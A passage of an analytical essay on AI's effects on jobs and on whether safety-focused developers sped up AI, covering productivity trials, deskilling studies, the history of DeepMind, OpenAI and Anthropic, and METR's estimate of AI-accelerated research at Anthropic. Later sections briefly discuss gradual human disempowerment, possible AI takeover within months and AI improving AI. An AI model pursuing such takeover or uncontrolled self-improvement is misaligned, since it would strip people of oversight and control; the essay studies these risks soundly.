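If AI does the tenth task as well, h is zero and so is the demand for accountants, however many clients there are. In the strong-demand case, accountants would have their best years just before firms stopped needing them. A rise in employment or wages is therefore poor evidence that an occupation is safe in the long run. The number of American bank tellers grew for decades after cash machines appeared, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number fell later, as customers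 began to bank on their phones.

Andreessen relies heavily on the point that accountants who lose their jobs can move to other work. He accuses people who fear mass unemployment of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. When machines make things cheaper, people can spend the money they save on other things, which someone has to produce. His firm still makes the argument. Fortune (2026) reported in May that David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy".

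Andreessen is right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but he also needs to show that people will do the new work. In the past they did, because machines could do only a few things. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term *reinstatement effect* for the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. For example, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% in 1850 to 17% in 1870, after horse-drawn machinery replaced much of the manual work. But industry grew at the same time and needed mechanics, managers and clerks.

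Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States from 1947 to 1987, displacement by automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the effect of new tasks fell to 0.35%. New tasks therefore don't necessarily offset displacement, and the balance was already getting worse before modern AI. These estimates are indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation from falls in labour's share of each industry's income that wages and the cost of capital couldn't explain. Other causes, such as growing monopoly power, would look the same in their data.

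Andreessen also considers what would happen if AI replaced all existing work. He answers that entrepreneurs would create new industries, and that if AI took over those jobs too, the cycle would repeat and everyone would get even richer. But this gives no reason for anyone to hire people in the new industries. Consumers could well be rich, but their money would have to come from shares or state payments rather than wages.

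A better argument uses comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that people can stay employed even when AI is more productive at every task, because employment depends on the *relative* cost of people and machines. If computing power is scarce and firms need it to design drugs, people may still do the accounts.

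This argument shows that there could be jobs, but not that they would pay enough to live on. If AI can do the accountant's week of work for $50, nobody will pay a person much more than $50 for the same work, and the price would fall further as companies built more chips. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some work, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 because that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, so their fate would depend more on politics than on the labour market.

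Even where people and AI complement each other, wages may not keep growing. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which AI improves as it gathers data. When tasks are strong complements, like cooking and washing-up in a restaurant, AI makes workers more productive but also crowds them into ever fewer tasks. In the long run these effects cancel exactly and wages stagnate. Workers do better in Gans and Goldfarb's model because it covers a single job that AI has only partly automated.

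Companies can copy a new AI skill to millions of machines in a day, while people may need years to invent a new kind of work and learn to do it. Earlier generations of displaced workers found jobs in new kinds of work. If AI also learns the new tasks within months, such jobs won't last long. Slower development wouldn't guarantee good jobs, but it would give people more time to find work they do better than AI.

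### The Turing trap

In a 2022 essay, "The Turing Trap", the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that since Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person, too many researchers have tried to imitate what people already do. He asked readers to imagine that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pottery and tunics, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because nobody in Greece was making those. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things.

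Brynjolfsson has a separate worry about power. A hospital has to listen to its nurses because it can't treat patients without them. If machines can do the nursing, a strike would no longer disrupt care, so the nurses lose their ability to bargain and some of their political influence. They come to depend on whoever owns the machines. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because the people who lose power would have no way to get it back. When technology makes workers more useful without replacing them, they can insist on a share of the gains.

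He also argued that businesses and governments favour replacement more than they should. American taxes are one reason. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of roughly 25% to 33%, and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. An employer may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no cheaper before tax.

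Governments can change their taxes more easily than they can tell developers to build only tools that augment people, because the same model can help one person and replace another. A senior lawyer who drafts contracts with AI is more capable than before, but the junior who used to draft them may have no work. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) assumes that tools for thinking replace the skill of carrying out a task, and may or may not make good judgement more valuable. If so, a tool will extend the abilities of people who contribute judgement and compete with people who sell the skill it replaces.

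### How much does AI help people at work?

The early trials found large gains, though the models they used are now far out of date. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant team by team. In the version they published in 2025, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced agents gained the most, while the best became slightly faster but the quality of their work slipped a little. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran a randomised experiment in 2023 with 453 professionals on short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

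Programmers gained as well. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those who had an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The trial was small, but it gives reason to doubt workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

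In February 2026 METR reported a follow-up with more recent tools. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. The trial had become hard to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thought AI was probably helping more than its figures suggested, since the missing tasks were likely to be the ones where AI saved the most time. The slowdown found in 2025 is therefore out of date, though the finding that people misjudge their own productivity may well still hold.

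These trials are good evidence for the modest version of the extension claim, that people do more with AI than without it. They can't support the stronger version, because none of them tested the AI alone.

### When the AI is better without help

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

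Whether the person or the AI was better at the task matters more than the average result. The combination usually beat both when the person was better, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. This was because people overruled some of the AI's correct answers and didn't catch enough of its wrong ones. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between options, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creation.

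The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used systems much weaker than today's, and their exact averages are a poor guide to current AI. The pattern is a bigger problem for the claim that AI extends human capability, because as AI improves, it outperforms its human partner in more kinds of work.

In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who used GPT-4 had access to a system that could outscore them, but they mostly failed to benefit from it. With training they would probably have done better, and written cases leave out much of a doctor's job, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or hasn't mentioned something. But AI systems have since improved far more than doctors have.

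In chess, the partnership between humans and computers was a temporary stage. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, and for years people cited this as proof that humans and machines played best together. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner who overrules one at normal playing speeds will usually make its play worse.

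Mathematics seems to be moving the same way, and faster. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and software can now check many such proofs without a mathematician. People still choose most of the problems, check that the formal statement means what they intended, and explain to each other why a result matters. AI research is further behind. AI writes most of the code at the leading developers, while people decide which experiments get a large share of the company's chips. These human contributions are real, but they are close to the tasks Licklider assigned to people in 1960, and there is no obvious reason AI could never learn to make them.

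Cost might keep people involved in a task even after AI could do all of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a step towards full automation. The last improvements in an AI's accuracy tend to be the most expensive. If it costs $1,000 to build a system that handles 90% of insurance claims correctly and $1 million to build one that handles 99.9%, a small insurer will buy the $1,000 system and pay someone to deal with the remaining claims.

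This explains why many firms will keep people for now. It is less reliable as a long-term forecast, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very quickly. If the million-dollar system costs $10,000 in a few years, the insurer may buy it after all. For most tasks with a clear right answer, AI therefore seems likely to extend human capability only temporarily, for a period that depends on how fast AI improves and gets cheaper. That period could be much longer in work where customers want a person, or where the law requires someone to take responsibility.

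### What happens to people's skills

A person can only correct an AI's mistakes if they know how to do the work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, where doctors had begun to use AI that points out growths which may become cancerous. In examinations *without* AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but wasn't a randomised trial, so something else, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the fall.

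Randomised trials have found similar effects on people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied almost a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom had help from GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students with no AI, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had no AI. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who used AI weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% in a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the rest.

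The support agents in Brynjolfsson's study had the opposite experience. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before it arrived, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. So AI can teach people as well as make them dependent, and the Turkish trial suggests that the outcome depends heavily on design. But workers with deadlines will usually prefer a tool that gives answers to one that gives hints, and so will most employers.

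### What has happened to jobs so far

Records of how people use AI show both extension and replacement. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models as *augmentation* when the user learns something, works through a task with the model or asks it to check their work, and as *automation* when the user hands the task over. Augmentation led by 57% to 43% in Anthropic's first report, in February 2025. Automation was slightly ahead that September, by 49% to 47%, and augmentation led again in January 2026, by 52% to 45%. Businesses that built Claude into their own software used it mostly for automation, which made up 77% of their use in the September report.

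These figures describe the customers of one company, which has an interest in how the results look. They also describe conversations rather than jobs, so someone who spends an hour improving a report with Claude counts as augmented even if they would once have paid a colleague to help.

Payroll data give more direct evidence. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI, controlling for other changes at each firm. Their main finding, as Fortune reports it, is a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, not in those where they use it for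 help, a point Andreessen Horowitz stresses in its essay.

The pattern fits the task model quite well, because junior staff often do the routine parts of a job, which AI can take over, while senior staff do the parts that depend on experience. But it could also reflect technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic, or the sharp rise in interest rates just before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford team still found the effect when it left out technology firms and computer jobs, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

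Other researchers have found almost no effect on workers. The Yale Budget Lab, which tracks how the mix of American occupations changes, wrote in April 2026 that its picture of AI's effect on the labour market "largely reflects stability", as Fortune reports. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. The workers said AI saved them about 3% of their time. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average changes of more than about 2%.

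These results can be reconciled. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a 16% fall among them would barely show in a national average. Danish firms may also have adopted AI more slowly or found it harder to change their staffing. And most of the data come from before AI agents could do a day of programming on their own. The best reading is that AI had not caused mass unemployment by early 2026 but had probably made it harder for some young people to start a career. If that continues, firms may later run short of experienced people because they trained too few beginners.

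### More capable people and a less capable humanity

Even if the optimists are right that every individual will have a brilliant and loyal assistant, humanity as a whole wouldn't necessarily have more control over its future. Hoffman and Beato want AI to increase both individual and collective agency, but most of their argument concerns individuals. KQED's *In “SuperAgency,” Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us* includes their comparison of AI to the car, which made each driver more mobile.

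The comparison to cars is more apt than Hoffman and Beato may have intended. Cars let each driver go further, and people then rebuilt cities around driving, until in many places an adult without a car could hardly hold a job or buy food. People had good reasons to buy cars, but few had chosen that result. Hoffman and Beato concede that people start this kind of process but "can't fully control it".

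With AI, the loss of control could go much further. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and five co-authors described what they called *gradual disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI can fill most of those roles, institutions can neglect people with little consequence to themselves. This is Brynjolfsson's point about the nurses, applied to whole countries. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument that year, comparing such a government to one that is funded by oil and has little reason to educate its citizens.

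A rich country might avoid this. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a well-run democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. That suggests countries should build strong institutions before AI makes people's labour less necessary, since institutions are harder to build in a hurry.

Kulveit also replied to the founders of Mechanize, whose essay he considers a clever justification for speeding up human disempowerment. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but objects that they ignore the possibility that it could become more so. A civilisation that acted more deliberately could choose which technologies to develop.

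AI could help with this too, for instance by working out agreements that many countries would accept, or by explaining a complicated law to the people who have to vote on it. Whether it does will depend on what people build and what they keep for themselves. Andreessen assumes that people will keep control when he describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people". Licklider was more careful, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

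## Did developers founded for safety speed up AI?

Some of the people who worried about AI earliest went on to found, fund or staff the companies that now set the pace of AI development. Critics say these people created the danger they had warned about, and much of the history supports this. It is harder to say how much sooner AI arrived because of them, or what people would have done with more time to adapt.

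### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to build AI. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of AI safety research, later bought a small stake. Google acquired the company in 2014.

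OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That May he emailed Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December. Two years later its co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". These emails were private until Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, so they are better evidence of what the founders thought than their speeches are.

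Dario Amodei led much of OpenAI's work on language models until he and a group of colleagues left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, describes a quarrel over safety, but also over Sam Altman's honesty and who should be in charge. One of those who left told Hao that they were "on a clock", because training a frontier model cost more each year and soon they would not be able to afford to compete.

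Other founders have since followed the same reasoning, distrusting whoever was ahead and concluding that they should build the technology themselves. Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause about two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months. Even if each founder was right to distrust the previous company, they turned one frontier developer into several.

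In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He was probably teasing a critic, and he left out much of what sped up AI. Google researchers who weren't particularly concerned with extinction risk invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Nvidia's chips were getting faster because people wanted better video games. The safety community supplied some early money, a lot of talented people and a reason to build AI quickly.

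### The charge against Anthropic's founders

In a 2025 essay, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, made the most detailed case against these developers. Ellen argued that eight people who worked together at OpenAI, and later founded, led or advised Anthropic, had acted as "moderate accelerationists". Ellen said they had sped up AI considerably while giving flawed reasons why doing so was safer. Ellen acknowledged that the essay was not balanced.

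An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong, but didn't have time to go through them. The employee also called Hao an unreliable source on the company and thought Ellen was wrong to dismiss Anthropic's published safety research.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and others at OpenAI published a paper on "scaling laws". They measured how badly a language model predicts text, a quantity called the loss (L), and found that it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power (C):

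L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only about 11%, but the pattern held over a huge range, so a company could estimate what an expensive training run would achieve before paying for it. Ellen thinks that anyone who wanted more time for safety should not have told competitors about this pattern. But researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar laws in 2017, and hardly anyone rushed to act on them, so the formula alone didn't start a race.

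GPT-3 probably did more to speed up AI. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when most researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues argued for scaling up gradually. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should build the biggest model quickly, hold it back, and use the lead to make it safe. But he didn't control the release, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, within weeks of announcing it.

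Ellen also overstates the case when she says that no other company was prepared to train such models on so much text. Google published an 11-billion-parameter model in October 2019, trained on about 750 gigabytes of text from the web, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters in February 2020. The largest model of the usual design had grown about elevenfold in the year after GPT-2. If that growth had continued, someone would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, eight or nine months after OpenAI did. But Google and Microsoft may have been responding to GPT-2, which some of the same group also built. Eight months is therefore a reasonable guess for the effect of GPT-3 alone, but too low for everything the group did at OpenAI.

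### How a safety technique became a product

Training from human feedback is the best example of safety research that also made AI more useful. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published an influential version in 2017 with Amodei, Legg and others. They wanted to teach an AI goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as a good backflip. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. A second model learns to give each clip a score, r, so that its scores predict the person's choices:

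P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the two scores are equal, each clip has a predicted 50% chance of winning. If A scores two points higher, its predicted chance is 88%. The AI then trains to get high scores. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Amodei wanted to try training language models with human feedback, which was one of his reasons for making them bigger. Without this training, GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same kind, because such lines often appear in lists on the web. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which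 it released that November.

In early 2023, Christiano assessed the consequences of his work on human feedback, which he had done because more ambitious ways of supervising AI would need it as a first step. He thought it had sped up AI only a little, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and because somebody was increasingly certain to use human feedback anyway as models improved. He also thought that avoiding it would have hidden what the models could do, so people would have underestimated them for longer and then had a more sudden shock.

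Christiano was judging his own work, but he seems right that others would soon have discovered the idea. His argument about timing is weaker. A pleasant, helpful chatbot caused a rush of investment that GPT-3, which was capable but awkward, had not. A chatbot trained only by imitation might have caused the same rush a little later, but nobody knows.

Safety and usefulness overlap well beyond chatbots. A company can sell an AI agent for longer and more valuable tasks if it can reliably catch the agent's mistakes. Finding out why a model gives false answers helps to make a better model. In 2022 Anthropic found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness badly lowered its small models' scores on standard language tests but raised those of its large ones. Companies therefore have a strong commercial incentive to do this kind of safety work, and they would have done much of it without any safety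 movement.

In their 2024 paper "Safetywashing", Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined whether AI safety tests measure anything separate from ability. They gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the results of each safety test followed that score. For TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean the two ranked models identically. A developer could therefore report progress on "truthfulness" just by training a bigger model.

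Small choices in test design changed the results a lot. Of two common measures of whether a model is as confident as it should be, one had a correlation with capability of about 0.95 and the other about 0.2. On tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, more capable models did worse. The study is of limited use for judging current models, but it influenced later tests. In 2025 Ren and others released one that separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty.

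A high correlation doesn't show that a piece of research was useless or harmful. If capable models tend to be more truthful, that is good news. But safety researchers who work on problems that more capable models tend to solve should expect to speed up AI a little, and their work is less needed than work on problems that bigger models don't solve.

### Money and products

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Ellen argues that the company would have struggled to start without backers who cared about safety. Tallinn replied that the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, and had chosen investors like him to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy. He conceded that his support might have helped them recruit. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, declined to invest, partly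 to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans. If Tallinn is right that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, his approval helped them more than his money did.

The sums soon exceeded what any philanthropist could give. In 2023 Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would require about $1 billion over 18 months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the documents for the company's stock market listing, reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

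Some of that money would have gone to other developers if Anthropic had never existed, but probably not all of it. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If Anthropic had only taken customers from OpenAI, total growth would not have sped up this much. Revenue pays for more computing power, so a more popular product also speeds up development of the next one.

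Anthropic was more cautious with its early products than with its fundraising. It had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 but kept it for research. In March 2023, it explained that it did not want to speed up AI capabilities, and that it had begun to release Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models was smaller. Some supporters took this as a promise never to push the frontier of capabilities. Employees later described it as a priority at the time, not a commitment.

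The company then began to compete on features. In 2023 Claude could read about 75,000 words at once, three times as much as ChatGPT. In March 2024 Anthropic released a model that many programmers preferred to its rivals, and in October it became the first large developer to release an agent that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these went far beyond the state of the art and that Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI, but still calls Anthropic reckless.

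Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 shows how little one company's caution can achieve. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks, which resulted in ChatGPT. If this is right, Anthropic's work on Claude sped up a rival's launch before the public had used Claude.

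Anthropic is again holding models back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause limits misuse by customers, but it doesn't necessarily stop progress, because a company can keep improving an unreleased model and use it to build the next one.

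### Would the time have mattered?

Ellen's charge depends on whether the advance would have come anyway, how much later it would have come, and whether people would have used the extra time well.

Language models like ChatGPT would almost certainly have come anyway. Google had built a chatbot called Meena by January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and decided not to release it. Two people who had worked on it left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

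The length of the delay is much less clear. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Hao found that Google's leaders refused to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a project with no clear use. But Character.AI shows that frustrated engineers could leave a slow company and find investors. A delay of one or two years seems more likely than one of five, though no evidence can settle it.

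A delay to chatbots might also have delayed dangerous AI by less time, because developers who started to scale up later would have had cheaper and better chips and could have caught up quickly. People call this a *hardware overhang*. For example, if developers could have made up two thirds of the lost time, a three-year delay to ChatGPT would have delayed more dangerous systems by one year. Christiano thinks the effect was real, and that avoiding it was worth more than all the extra safety work slower progress would have allowed. Ellen objects that buying chips encourages manufacturers to build more of them, so early scaling made later progress faster too. Both effects exist, and nobody has measured which is larger.

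An extra year to prepare around 2020 might well have produced a few good safety papers but no laws. Only a few hundred researchers worked on technical AI safety before ChatGPT, and they couldn't experiment on models that didn't exist yet. Governments began to set up AI safety institutes in 2023, after ChatGPT had got their attention.

An example shows how much the answers matter. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and that each year people use well removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If dangerous AI arrives D years later and people use a share u of that time well, the risk falls by

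10 × (1 − 0.9^(uD)) percentage points.

| Delay to dangerous AI | A tenth of the time used well | Half | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Even if we leave out the case of no delay, the largest result is about fifty times the smallest. If the safety research of Anthropic's founders has lowered the risk by one percentage point, that would more than make up for bringing dangerous AI forward by six months. It would make up for three years only if people would have wasted at least two thirds of that time. The history doesn't firmly establish that the delay would have been long, that people would have used it well, or that the research has very little value. Ellen's confidence that the founders' safety work can't compensate for the speed-up depends on all three.

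The benefits of getting AI earlier also matter. By the break-even calculation for people now alive, a one-year delay in which people made use of half the time would not be worthwhile if AI would end all deaths, but would easily be worthwhile if AI would prevent only a tenth of them.

An extra year to work on safety is probably worth more now than it was in 2020. Many more people work on safety, they have powerful models to study, and governments are at least paying attention. Christiano, who thought that slower progress in the early years would have helped little, now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano's principles may not have changed, since someone can consistently think that extra time matters much more in 2026 than it did in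 2020. This difference makes the current speed of safety-focused developers more important than their past.

### How fast Anthropic is moving now

The best evidence on this comes from METR, the evaluator that ran the programming trials. METR staff, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how they studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment. It compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores.

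| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life". The figures cover well-specified tasks, which AI tends to learn fastest, so progress on messier work may be slower.

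A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, g_C, methods have to make up the whole difference. With g_M for the old rate of progress in methods, they must now improve

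2 + g_C / g_M

times as fast as before. That is 3 times if the two rates used to be equal, and 2.5 times if methods improved twice as fast as computing power grew. Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, researchers have to work 9 times as fast to find improvements 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 in methods, which gives 4 to 9 in labour, and then guesses about 10 because ideas get harder to find.

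Anthropic's staff put the figure at around 12, but METR's own trial showed that programmers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Cotra's estimate also relies on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. If work counted for 70%, the range would be about 2.7 to 4.8.

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover estimates of progress in methods, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment for that finding.

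Anthropic said it withheld the information because publishing it could accelerate other developers. That is a good reason, and withholding is the opposite of what its founders did when they published the scaling laws in 2020. But a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes visible when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

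Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for such a speed-up. In Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic was slow to say that it might be there:

- **May:** METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.
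- **August:** In a public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version that METR read called a larger speed-up plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.
- **5 November:** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
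- **10 November:** Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The day before that last statement, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where research is heading. That is fair, but the difference between the public and private versions in August is harder to excuse, because "not yet 2" is technically true of 1.97 but obscures how close it is to 2.

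On 12 September, in the middle of METR's visit, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) draws the same contrast. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as saying that Anthropic won't do most of the slowing down alone.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take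 a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

These numbers are hard to compare with METR's because code and running time are only inputs to progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, while METR found progress only about twice as fast. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these inputs.

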